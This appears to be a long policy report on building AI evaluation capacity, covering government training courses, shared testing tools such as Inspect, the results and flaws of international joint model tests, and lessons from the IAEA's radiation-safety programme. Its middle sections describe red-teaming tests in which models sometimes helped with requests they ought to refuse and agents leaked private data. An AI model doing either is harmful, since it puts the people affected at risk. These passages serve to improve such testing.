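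AI Safety Asia, a non-profit organisation, runs courses on AI safety for civil servants. Teaching them is a good way to change practice because they write the contracts under which governments buy AI. A civil servant who understands evaluation can ask for test results, or for access to the exact version of a model that the public will use, before the contract is signed, while the supplier still wants the sale. The number of later contracts that require either of these would therefore be a better measure of the courses' effect than the number of certificates awarded.

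### Fellowships for researchers

Some programmes train people to do safety research full-time. MATS, for instance, pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Of everything on offer, these fellowships have the clearest focus on safety. Some of their organisers also survey former fellows about their careers, which gives better evidence than completion rates because it shows what people did after the course ended.

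A career survey can still exaggerate what a fellowship achieved. Suppose 80 out of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later. People apply to these programmes because they want such careers, so perhaps 60 of those 80 would have found safety jobs anyway, and the fellowship changed the careers of only 20. This is a selection effect, which arises when the people who received help already differed from those who didn't. The organisers could reduce it by also surveying applicants who narrowly missed a place.

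Fellowships may also move expertise away from the countries that have the least of it. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) cite an estimate that 42 percent of top AI researchers move abroad, and argue that this weakens AI research in the countries they leave. If a fellow from Nairobi takes a job at a laboratory in London, the fellowship can count her as a success, and she may well do more for AI safety there than she could have at home, but Kenya's regulators would have one less expert to consult.

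### From Beijing to Gondar

In April 2026, lecturers from ten African countries took a course in Beijing that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) ran with Peking University and ASRIC, a research council of the African Union. The organisers wanted the lecturers to teach AI at their own universities afterwards. *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?* (王, 2026) reports that one of them, Kedir Yassin Hussen, returned to the University of Gondar in Ethiopia and taught a six-day course there in May for students and fellow staff.

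The course's early reach is encouraging. Within about a month of the course, Kedir was teaching its material to people who had never been to Beijing. Khaled Ghedira, the vice-chair of ASRIC, said in July that some of the other lecturers had also begun to teach. Training lecturers is a cheap way to reach many people, because the organisers pay for one traveller, who can teach a new class every year.

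How much Gondar can now do alone is less clear. Kedir had the skill to teach the material and did so once, which puts him on the third step of the adoption ladder for teaching. But his sessions ran on computing resources from FlagOS, a BAAI software project, and Ghedira said that continuing such training would require African institutions to take ownership of it and form long-term partnerships. The account of the six days also comes from FlagOS, which has an interest in making the training look successful, and it doesn't include how many people attended or how much they learned.

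The lecturers in Beijing studied processor design, how to make code run efficiently on a particular chip, and how to split the training of one model across many machines. They practised on FlagOS, which runs AI on different kinds of chips. The course taught computing and no safety practices, as its name, the AI Compute Faculty Development Initiative, suggests. It responds to a real shortage, since Okolo and Raji found that many universities in poorer countries lack advanced computing equipment, up-to-date curricula and specialised staff.

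Training that spreads from teacher to teacher can pass on only what the first course covered. Suppose 20 lecturers attend a course in Beijing and each later teaches 30 people. Adding a two-hour session on testing models could reach 600 people at little extra cost. Without it, those people would learn about testing only if their lecturer happened to add it. A donor interested in safety might therefore do better to pay for two hours in an existing course than to set up a new one.

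Computing skills could help with safety indirectly. For example, a university that can run an open model on its own machines can test how the model behaves in Amharic without a supplier's permission. But computing time has to be shared. Fitsum Assamnew Andargie, who leads an AI laboratory at Addis Ababa University and spoke for Ethiopia at the session on the UN's network, said that demand rose quickly when his students got access to the laboratory's own servers. The laboratory then needed staff and procedures to allocate computing time, and an evaluation would have to compete for that time with everyone's research.

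The same skills can also create new safety work. When a ministry uses a chatbot through a commercial supplier, the supplier may filter dangerous requests and watch for abuse. If the ministry instead runs an open model on local servers, it has to provide these protections itself or go without them. The UN panel suggested that countries can avoid many of AI's risks by building narrow systems or adapting open models. This is plausible for a tool that only identifies crop diseases, but less convincing for a general chatbot whose operators have learned to run it but not to test it.

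Nobody has reported whether anyone in Gondar has tested a model since May, and there may not have been much need yet. Fitsum said that researchers were spending more time on experiments than on turning the results into services other people could use, so the university may not have had a launch to postpone.

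## Do shared evaluation tools and joint tests make practice more alike?

The British and Singaporean governments both give away software for testing AI models, so lecturers in Gondar who wanted to test a model in Amharic wouldn't have to write their own. Anyone who uses this software also adopts many of its makers' decisions about how to test, which could make testing more alike in many countries without anybody requiring it. Government institutes have also tested the same models together three times and compared their results.

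### How a testing framework works

*Inspect*, which the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, is an open-source framework for testing AI models, so anyone can use and change its code for free. According to its documentation, a test in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a list of questions or tasks, usually with the right answers. The solver is the procedure that gives each one to the model and collects the response. It may send only the question, ask the model to reason step by step, or let the model use tools over many steps. The scorer grades the response, either by a fixed rule, such as looking for an exact match, or by asking another AI model to judge it.

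For the labour ministry's benefits chatbot, the dataset would be the 300 questions that native speakers helped write. The solver would send each question to the chatbot, and the scorer would check whether the reply gave the correct deadline. Because the parts are separate, a neighbouring country could borrow the questions and grade the answers its own way.

Each part involves choices that can change the score, such as how long an answer may be before the software cuts it off, how much randomness the model should use in choosing its words, and whether "the 5th of May" matches "5 May". People who write a test from scratch have to think about at least some of these choices. Inspect's more than 200 ready-made evaluations come with the choices already made, so people who run one may never notice them.

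Singapore's Project Moonshot does much the same job as the UK's Inspect, and it is also open-source and comes with public tests. The main difference in the joint exercises was that the UK used Inspect to test hacking skills, while Singapore used Moonshot to test whether models behave safely in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore then added the translated prompts and the scoring measures to Moonshot so that others could use them.

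Interest in Inspect is easier to show than routine use. The OECD lists it in a public catalogue of AI tools, and an undated snapshot in Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* records 1,281 stars and 286 forks on GitHub, the website that hosts the code. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy, so neither measures how many tests people run. These figures are nearly useless for measuring adoption by companies, because a star could come from an engineer whose company runs Inspect before every release or from a student who never opened it.

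The evidence about governments is better. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of models' hacking skills that Australia and the EU's AI Office ran with the UK, using British code to convert the models' output into Inspect's format. Australia and the AI Office have therefore reached at least the third step of the adoption ladder, doing it once. Routine use would mean that the AI Office ran such tests whenever an important model came out, without anyone in London organising them.

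### The network behind the joint tests

NAAIMES, the network that organised these tests, began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the network described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

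In December 2025 the network took its present name and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a new focus on the science of measurement. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, pointed out that the new name leaves out the word "safety".

NIST, the American standards agency, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its AI centre takes part in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and that it would keep advocating for US interests. Governments with different aims can still agree on how to measure a model, because that doesn't commit them to any view of how much risk is acceptable.

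The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| Languages and hacking, early 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts across ten languages, and two sets of hacking tasks | Singapore and the UK, with extra runs by Japan and Australia |
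| Agents, mid-2025 | Four main models, all unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and 119 hacking tasks | Singapore, the UK, Australia and the EU, with variations by France and South Korea |

An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as an email account or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise.

### One model, three scores

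*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports a pilot in which three institutes gave the same school maths problems to the same model and got different results. The US institute measured 96.4 percent correct, the UK institute 94.8 and the Singapore institute 89.9. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore institutes had used the same examples.

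The teams then exchanged code and read the transcripts together. They found that their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the response and in how much text it let the model write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Its error rate fell from 10.1 percent to 3.8, so the test had caused about three-fifths of the mistakes Singapore first attributed to the model.

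The institutes found the problem because they had written their tests separately and the results differed. If all three had used Singapore's original code, they would probably all have measured about 90 percent and seen no reason to investigate. A shared tool makes results more alike, but it can also give everyone the same wrong result. Medical laboratories guard against this with proficiency tests, in which the organiser already knows what each sample contains.

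Another safeguard is to share the method but not all of the code. Singapore and South Korea did this in a later test of whether agents leak private data, reported in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*. They agreed on scoring criteria, but each built its own test environment to see whether using different environments changed the findings.

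The gap was wider on the pilot's reading test, where the US scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had spent extra time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave basic instructions.

The better approach depends on the purpose. A ministry that wants to know how a chatbot will serve ordinary claimants should phrase questions as claimants would. An evaluator checking whether a model could help a criminal should try hard to get the best out of it, since the criminal will too. But if a government bought only models that scored at least 75, the same model would qualify if tested in Washington or Singapore but not if tested in London.

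For the hacking tests in early 2025, the institutes agreed on prompts beforehand and ran everything in Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reported that this sped up the review and saved time the institutes might otherwise have spent reconciling their interpretations.

The agent exercise then measured how much individual settings matter. The UK, Australia and the EU gave two models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect. More randomness lowered one model's performance but not the other's. One model ran out of its text allowance in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder set of tasks, yet doubling the allowance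 hardly helped.

The choice of tasks mattered most, since both models did far better on one of the two sets than on the other. Two institutes could therefore use the same Inspect settings and still reach very different conclusions about a model if they picked different tests from Inspect's library. Results from only two models don't show that the same settings are harmless elsewhere, and the text limit that barely mattered here had been one of the causes of Singapore's low maths score.

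### Translation can change the test

To compare safety across languages, the institutes translated English and Japanese prompts, many of them requests that the model ought to refuse. Small changes in wording sometimes changed the request. For example, one English prompt used the word "forge" for handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. A model that refused in English and helped in Malay might have equally good safeguards in both languages, because the requests were different.

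The law can differ too. Canada's institute translated prompts into Cantonese for readers from Hong Kong, but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and the Canadian reviewers noted that his copyright in Canada had expired on 1 January 2016. Supplying the poem would not have broken Canadian law, so the prompt no longer tested whether the model would help with copyright infringement.

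Testing agents created a further problem because the institutes also had to translate parts of the computer code. Sometimes they translated a name in the task but not in the tool the agent needed, and the tool failed. This could lower a model's safety score even if the model had done nothing dangerous, because in some tasks an agent failed if it couldn't finish a harmless job, just as it did if it leaked a password. The average pass rates of 46 percent for one model and 23 percent for the other therefore don't mean that the agents did harm the rest of the time.

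A country that borrows a foreign test should expect to rewrite part of it. Checking a borrowed test takes the same local knowledge that the labour ministry needs for its own 300 questions.

### Automated graders miss harmful answers

Testers often use another AI model to grade chatbot replies because there can be thousands to read. In the language exercise, people who spoke each language then checked the model's grades. Their judgments differed from the model's on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they differed on no more than 5 percent.

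These rates can make a grader look better than it is. Japan's institute published a breakdown for 400 Japanese answers from one of the models. Human reviewers found 81 unacceptable, but the grader accepted 40 of those. It never rejected an answer that the humans accepted, so the two disagreed about acceptability in only 10 percent of cases, even though the grader missed about half of the unacceptable answers. For the other model, it missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers. A ministry that trusted this grader would think its chatbot was much safer than it was.

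The grader's most common mistake was accepting an answer because it included a warning. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would require and advised the user to consult a lawyer. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it still helped the user.

Graders did worse with agents, whose behaviour is harder to follow. In the agent exercise, one grader disagreed with humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and a second grader on 23 to 41 percent. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The second grader's developer says it supports only English, so its poor results are no surprise, but a new testing institute might easily use it for other languages too, to save money.

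Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. They disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and about how much detail makes an answer useful to a criminal. Only one person reviewed the Telugu answers in the language exercise. Some reviewers could see the grader's verdict before giving their own, which may have biased them towards it.

The institutes fixed that last problem in the agent exercise by keeping the grader's verdicts separate from the sheet that reviewers filled in. They also used two graders instead of one. These changes are small, but they are among the best evidence that joint testing improves practice, because the institutes made them after seeing a weakness in their method, without a regulator telling them to.

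### Taking part without running the test

Joint tests could also teach less experienced institutes how to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes what each member did in all three exercises, based on the published records. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office also ran tests or variations in at least one exercise.

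Kenya's role grew over time. In the language exercise, its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. In the agent exercise, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, on risks such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools agents needed to attempt them. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any exercise. Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded runs either, so a lack of money can't fully explain this. Either country may have chosen its role, and the reports may leave out some of what participants did.

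Kenya's institute may therefore have learned to write and judge a test without being able to run one. The software is free, but Adan and colleagues found no public evidence that the institute has its own computing power for testing. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the exercise. This would slow joint tests, since somebody would have to help the newcomers, but it would also make the tests a form of capacity building.

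### Written advice, and what outsiders can check

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations built. The network can't penalise evaluators who ignore the guide, but outsiders could check compliance with much of its advice.

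| Recommendation | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Report the uncertainty of each result | The published report |
| State the model version, the provider and the settings | The published report, and a repeat of the test to confirm them |
| Check automated grades against human judgement on a sample | The sample, with both sets of grades |
| Keep full records of every run | Access to the records |
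| Never adjust the test on the questions used for the final score | Dated records of all runs, including discarded ones |
| Decide what the test is for before running it | A dated plan from before the test |

The advice about adjusting the test is the hardest to verify, because an evaluator could ignore it without leaving any trace in the published report. The network says ignoring it is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. An evaluator who keeps rewording a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions learns little about how it will do on new ones. The network therefore suggests dividing the questions. With 100 of them, an evaluator might use 3 to see how the model behaves, use 75 to improve the prompt, and keep the remaining 22 unseen until the final scoring.

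Other items can be checked from the report alone. By the guide's standard, the network's early work was uneven. In the pilot, the UK and the US gave a margin of error for their maths and reading scores, but Singapore didn't. The safety scores in both later exercises came from a single run in each language, whereas the guide recommends several. The institutes disclosed this, and the guide didn't exist yet, so it would be unfair to call it a violation. A better check would be whether their next joint report includes repeated runs.

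The guide covers existing tests with automatic grading, mostly of what a model can do. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, advice on writing new tests, and the interpretation of results. A ministry that has written 300 questions of its own would find useful advice on running them and on checking whether they are varied enough or too easy, but none on how to write better questions or what score is good enough to launch.

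Members have begun to fill some of these gaps. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network said it would turn to agents next. The same post summarises a paper by France's institute, which advises evaluators with little money to start by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. This advice may do more for safety than more guidance on test settings, since a test that can't change any decision isn't worth paying for.

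Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, except for details that would help attackers, such as successful ways around a model's safeguards. The exception is sensible, but it will make tests of the most dangerous abilities the hardest for outsiders to check. Members have not agreed on a common report format. They still hadn't settled how flexible a template should be after their December 2025 meeting, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

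### The Paris promise

On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed a declaration that goes further than the guide. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), they committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test tools, red-teaming methods and results.

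A repository would help the lecturers in Gondar more than another summit would, if somebody keeps it up to date. The declaration sets no deadline for the repository and names nobody to run or pay for it. Under the declaration, signatories face no penalty for publishing nothing and can decide for themselves which findings are sensitive.

The declaration says that NAAIMES can help make methods and results easier to compare, but of the network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK signed it. Singapore, which ran most of the language tests, did not sign, and neither did Kenya, the United States or Google.

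### Do common tests change decisions?

The hope is that people who use the same tools will come to share a norm that launching an untested model is careless. But common tools may only standardise measurement, without changing anyone's decisions.

The three exercises support the claim about measurement, because institutes found errors in each other's work, agreed on methods in advance and improved how they check automated graders. The exercises provide almost no evidence about decisions, because they weren't designed to affect any. The three named models were already public, so no release depended on the results. In the exercise on languages and hacking, the network told readers not to use the results to judge whether a system was "unsafe or appropriate for release". The full report on the language tests doesn't show which model got which scores, so a ministry couldn't use it to choose between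 them.

Free software also doesn't reduce the cost of acting on a bad result. In the earlier example with invented units, Inspect could save the ministry some of the 6 units it would spend on know-how, but none of the 50 that a delay would cost.

Common measurement might make a norm possible. A rule such as "don't launch below 75" means little when three competent institutes can score the same model at 73, 78 and 83. Suppose two ministries test the same chatbot on the same 100 questions, it answers 62 correctly for both, and only one of them launches it. That ministry has to defend its decision, at least if the result is public, because it can't say its test was harsher than the other ministry's.

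Publishing results may therefore matter more than the software, and the promise in Paris to publish them in a standard format could become the most useful part of the declaration. If a signatory published a bad score on a shared test and then delayed or restricted the model without being legally required to, that would support the hopeful view. If signatories publish only good scores, or publish bad ones and still release their models on schedule, the alternative is probably right.

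## What did the IAEA's technical cooperation do for nuclear safety?

Joint AI tests are too new for us to know whether they change decisions, but nuclear safety has a much longer record. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated organisation in Vienna, has spent decades helping countries use nuclear technology and, more slowly, helping them use it safely.

Much of this work concerns hospitals and factories rather than power stations. Some radiotherapy machines contain a capsule of radioactive material, called a radiation source, which can kill people who handle it unprotected. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open, and four people died. To prevent such accidents, a country needs a list of its sources, a law on who may own them, and an inspector who notices when a clinic closes. A foreign expert can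 help with all three, but the country has to keep paying the inspector after the expert leaves.

### Who asks, who pays and who decides

Countries propose their own projects. According to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), they develop the proposals with IAEA staff for about a year, and the Agency's 35-member Board of Governors then approves or rejects them. A typical project lasts three or four years and combines equipment, expert visits, training courses and fellowships abroad.

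The IAEA's director general told the Board that the technical cooperation programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024. According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), the programme spent €137.3 million that year, including €20.6 million (15 percent) on safety and security. Health, food and nuclear education each received more. "Security" here means protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, so safety alone received less than 15 percent.

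Because countries choose what to ask for, the share spent on safety and security varies a lot by region. It was 27 percent in Europe but only 8 percent in Africa, where nearly half the spending went to health. A health minister whose country has one radiotherapy machine may reasonably want a second more than an inspector. But a programme that waits for requests can therefore give the least safety help to the countries with the weakest regulators.

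Member states pay for the programme through a voluntary fund, and each has a target share. The United States' share is 25 percent and China's is 14.7 percent. In 2024 the fund received 95 percent of its target, although 50 of 177 members paid nothing. Payments reached 99.6 percent of the target in 2025, according to G-77 and China (2026), a statement by a bloc of developing countries. The bloc also complained that total new resources for the programme had fallen.

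The same bloc told the Board that nuclear security should not be a condition for technical cooperation projects, and that nuclear safety should not hamper the transfer of peaceful technology. The bloc's members receive much of the assistance and some sit on the Board, so the Agency can't easily attach conditions they dislike.

### Inspections for weapons, and a rule about safety

The IAEA is better known for its safeguards inspections, which check whether a government has diverted nuclear material to weapons, but a different department runs technical cooperation. Safeguards inspectors don't check whether hospital staff wear radiation badges, for example. Countries also didn't need to accept full safeguards to get assistance. GAO found that 17 states and territories without a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force received about $6.7 million in 2007. Fear of safeguards inspectors therefore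 explains little about whether a country set up a good radiation regulator.

The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, requires it to apply its safety standards to any operation that uses materials, services, equipment or information it has provided. Recipient governments accept this in writing through a standard clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Safety Standards and Measures*, that obliges them to apply the Agency's standards to operations that use the assistance.

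The Statute also allows the Agency to stop assistance and take back the equipment if a recipient breaks the terms of a project and doesn't correct the problem in a reasonable time (English text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's law gazette, 1974).

The rule applies only to the assisted operation, not to the whole country. If the Agency gives a hospital a radiotherapy machine, the hospital has to run that machine by the Agency's standards. The rule doesn't cover an older machine that a clinic across town bought from a private company. But the most useful safety practices, such as keeping a national list of radiation sources, only work if they cover both kinds of machine.

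### Ten years of advice that governments didn't follow

The IAEA sent more than 60 missions between 1984 and 1992 to examine how countries protected people from radiation and recommend improvements. It also paid for training, laboratories and help with legislation.

In 1993 the IAEA surveyed the countries in the programme and found that at least 52 still lacked an adequate system of radiation protection. Most of the 52 had already received a mission. Paulo Barretto, an IAEA director, wrote in the Agency's magazine, the IAEA Bulletin (1999), that governments "for one reason or another" were not following the advice. He concluded that more assistance alone would not motivate them to build the basic legal and technical arrangements.

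Organisations that provide assistance rarely say this about their own work, which makes the admission more credible. The survey can't show how much worse the 52 countries would have been without help, and a list of failures leaves out any country that took the advice and improved. Still, the survey is evidence against the idea that governments will usually act once someone explains what to do.

The survey doesn't fully support Barretto's conclusion about motivation. Some of these governments may have wanted to follow the advice but had nobody who could draft a law. The same ambiguity applies to the ministry that has never tested its chatbot. The Agency's next project didn't show which problem was responsible, because it tried to fix both at once.

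### The Model Project

The Agency started its Model Project on radiation protection in 1994, planning to admit five or six countries a year. After the survey it admitted all 52, and by September 2004 the number had grown to 91, according to *A Proactive Approach for Improving Radiation Safety* by Mrabit, O'Donnell and Nogueira de Oliveira.

Besides advising, IAEA staff now drafted laws with local officials, briefed ministers and members of parliament, and went along on training inspections. They supplied model legislation that a country could adapt, and software for keeping a register of its radiation sources. In return, each government had to approve a plan with a timetable before work began. It also had to appoint a national coordinator with enough authority to make decisions, according to an article in the IAEA Bulletin (2006).

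The same article describes a stronger incentive, which the Agency called its "Conditions for Assistance". The Agency would buy a radiation source for a country only if the country could show, at the time of its request, that it had adequate safety arrangements for that technology. This gave a health minister who wanted a radiotherapy machine a reason to care about the country's radiation law.

The project divided the work into five milestones. The first was having a law and a regulator, because the other four depend heavily on them.

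| Milestone | What a country needs | Position in 2004, among 87 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Law and regulator | A law, regulations, an independent regulator, a register of sources, and a system of permits and inspections | About 60 percent had finished |
| 2. Protection of workers | Radiation badges, checks of workplaces, and records of doses | 55 percent had the essentials of both this and milestone 1 |
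| 3. Protection of patients | Control of doses in X-rays, radiotherapy and nuclear medicine | Most countries still had substantial work to do |
| 4. Protection of the public | Control of waste and consumer products, and monitoring of the environment | Most countries still had substantial work to do |
| 5. Emergencies | Plans and equipment for responding to an accident | Most countries still had substantial work to do |

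The 55 percent figure, which represents 48 countries, comes from another article in the IAEA Bulletin (2006). The Agency had expected countries to complete everything in five years, but they took an average of six years to reach the first milestone.

From 2003 the Agency rated each part of a milestone on a scale from 0 to 3. A country got 0 if it didn't meet the requirement, 1 if it partly met it, 2 if it partly met it and was carrying out a plan to do the rest, and 3 if it fully met it. This scale was more informative than the earlier labels, such as "started" or "progressed", but a country could still move from 1 to 2 by starting to carry out a plan, before safety had improved.

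### Laws came more easily than inspections

Within the first milestone, countries got further with laws and regulations than with setting up regulators and inspections. By June 2004, more than 80 percent of the 87 countries had passed a suitable radiation law or nearly had, and more than 75 percent had adopted regulations. But only 65 percent had an effectively independent regulator with legal powers, and 60 percent had hired enough qualified people to run it. Mrabit and colleagues reported only that "more than half" had a working inspection system that covered the main sources.

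Surface adoption would produce this pattern if it were common, because passing a law takes effort once and the Agency could supply most of the text, while inspections cost money every year. But honest governments working through the list in order would produce the same pattern, and figures from a single year can't distinguish a country that had stalled from one that was still making progress.

Earlier progress reports were probably too generous. Barretto wrote in the IAEA Bulletin in 1999 that about 70 percent of the participating countries had achieved at least the first milestone. Converting the regional percentages in his article to numbers of countries shows that about 35 of the 52 had a law in force, which is close to 70 percent. But only about 20 had regulations in force, and about 25 had a system for permits and inspections, although the milestone required both. It seems a country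 could be counted as reaching the milestone mainly by passing the law.

Results also differed by region. In November 2004, 68 percent of participating countries in Europe had the essentials of the first two milestones, compared with 63 percent in Asia and the Pacific, 57 percent in Latin America and 40 percent in Africa.

Most of the delays had mundane causes. Parliaments took years to pass laws. Trained staff left because their salaries were too low, and several agencies claimed responsibility for the same thing. Elections brought in ministers who had never heard of the project, and some of the IAEA's regional managers had to start again with an entirely new team. Wars interrupted work in other countries. Every government had made a formal promise to the project, but that didn't prevent these problems.

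Lithuania did much better. It had almost no system of radiation protection when it left the Soviet Union. It began to carry out its action plan in 1995 and passed laws on radiation protection and radioactive waste a few years later. Between 1995 and 1998 it also measured radon, a natural radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer, and its radiation centre then examined homes and offices in some regions where levels were above the national average. Visitors from other small countries have come to learn from the centre. Its director, Albinas Mastauskas, told the IAEA Bulletin that the Agency can't help without strong government support. Lithuania was preparing to join the European Union in the same years, which gave its government other reasons to improve.

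### More help, or a reason to use it?

The Model Project seems to have achieved far more than the decade of advice before it. In 1993 at least 52 countries lacked an adequate system. Eleven years later, 48 countries, including some of the 35 that joined the project later, had reached its first two milestones, which covered the essentials for regulation and for protecting workers. Mrabit and colleagues wrote that the "vast majority" of the original 52 had done so. If that means 40 or more, at most eight of the later arrivals had reached both milestones. The original group had been in the project longest, but the Agency had picked those countries because they were weak, so it is hard to attribute their progress to the project taking easy cases.

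However, the Agency invited every country with a known weakness, which was sensible policy but left no comparison group. Some of these countries would have passed a radiation law in those years anyway, especially those that had just become independent and were writing new laws in many areas.

It is also unclear which part of the project worked. The condition on radiation sources may have made the difference, because the Agency had offered training and advice before and many governments had ignored them. But yearly spending on radiation safety also doubled, from $3.5 million before 1994 to $7 million, and assignments for experts and lecturers rose from 200 a year to more than 500. The help was better designed too, since a draft law is more useful to a busy official than a recommendation to write one.

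The condition can't have been sufficient, because many countries that faced it still failed. It also would have done little on its own for a country without a single lawyer who understood radiation. Most plausibly, the help and the condition addressed different obstacles. In terms of the earlier example with invented units, the Agency both paid for the know-how and offered a reward for using it. Their effects can't be separated, because nobody tried offering the new, more intensive help to some countries without the condition.

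The project was cheap. It spent $43.3 million over ten years, less than half a million dollars per participating country, although other national and regional projects added to the total spending.

The milestones record whether a country had a law, a regulator or a set of badges. The published results don't show whether harm fell, such as whether fewer workers received dangerous doses or fewer sources went missing. Serious accidents are too rare for a single country to learn much from its own count. Workers' doses would have been a better measure, since nearly 80 percent of the countries had a central record of them by 2004, at least for external radiation.

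The shortage persisted after the project ended. *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety*, a later IAEA guide, notes that evaluations over many years have found that many states lacked an adequate system.

### Reviews by other countries' experts

Between 1999 and 2003, teams of foreign experts visited 50 countries in the Model Project to check on progress. A team usually had four to six members, who stayed several days, examined the evidence and recommended changes. These visits are called peer reviews because the reviewers do similar work in their own countries. Unlike an inspection, a peer review happens only if the government asks for it, and the reviewers can't punish anyone.

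According to the IAEA Bulletin, a good result in these reviews helped a country qualify for radiation sources. The reviews are therefore not evidence of what reviewers can achieve through advice alone.

The IAEA still runs several kinds of peer review, and the most informative are those with a follow-up visit. In 2015, it reviewed how the United Arab Emirates, one of the original 52 countries, protected workers from radiation. Seven reviewers and an IAEA coordinator returned in 2022 to check whether the recommendations had been followed, and concluded that the country had made significant improvements, according to Gulf Today's *IAEA experts conclude UAE made significant improvements towards occupational radiation protection* (2022). This shows that recommendations can lead to action without a penalty. But the government asked for the return visit, and governments are more likely to invite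 reviewers back when they have progress to show.

Peer reviewers do criticise their hosts. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a team visiting Malta praised the regulator's close contact with the government but said the country's main challenge was to establish a national policy and strategy for safety. A follow-up visit could easily check whether Malta has published a strategy, but it would take longer to check whether anyone uses it.

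Nuclear power stations have a separate system of review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996. Every three years, each member writes a report on how it meets the treaty's obligations. Other members send written questions about the report and discuss it at a meeting in Vienna, where they agree on challenges that the country should address. The country has to explain in its next report what it did about them. The drafters deliberately left out penalties for countries that do nothing, because they wanted governments to join and speak openly.

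The follow-up makes it awkward to report no progress for years in front of other regulators. But it relies on each country's own reports, which members don't send inspectors to verify. A regulator could truthfully describe a new procedure that its staff rarely use.

The limits of the Convention became clearer after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have obliged members to upgrade existing power stations to prevent long-term contamination outside the site. Members couldn't agree on it at a conference in 2015, so they adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration contains similar principles but isn't binding, and it calls for improvements to old plants only where these are "reasonably practicable". Members then agreed to cover the principles in their reports. Downs and colleagues would probably see a demanding rule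 that failed because it was costly, while Chayes and Chayes might see an early agreement that could lead to a stronger one. After more than a decade, the declaration still hasn't become a binding amendment.

### What the evaluators could find out

GAO picked a sample of technical cooperation projects and planned to assess how much they had improved the safety and security of nuclear facilities around the world. The IAEA didn't let it interview the officials who oversaw those projects, so GAO examined management instead. Its report therefore provides no evidence on whether the projects improved safety.

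The Agency couldn't have answered this question well itself. The programme set twelve performance measures in 2002. By the Agency's own account in 2006, it had met or exceeded six and missed one, couldn't measure another, and gave no assessment of the remaining four. Even the measures it met were little evidence of results. One was whether more member states were paying their full share into the fund, which matters for the programme's finances but doesn't show whether any hospital became safer. GAO suggested counting new safety regulations or additional cancer patients treated.

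The Agency's internal auditors reached a similar conclusion in 2007. In the projects they sampled, almost half of the performance measures had no baseline, meaning a record of the situation before the project started, and half had no target. Suppose a project's staff report that 40 hospitals now check their X-ray machines every year. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether that is more or fewer than before.

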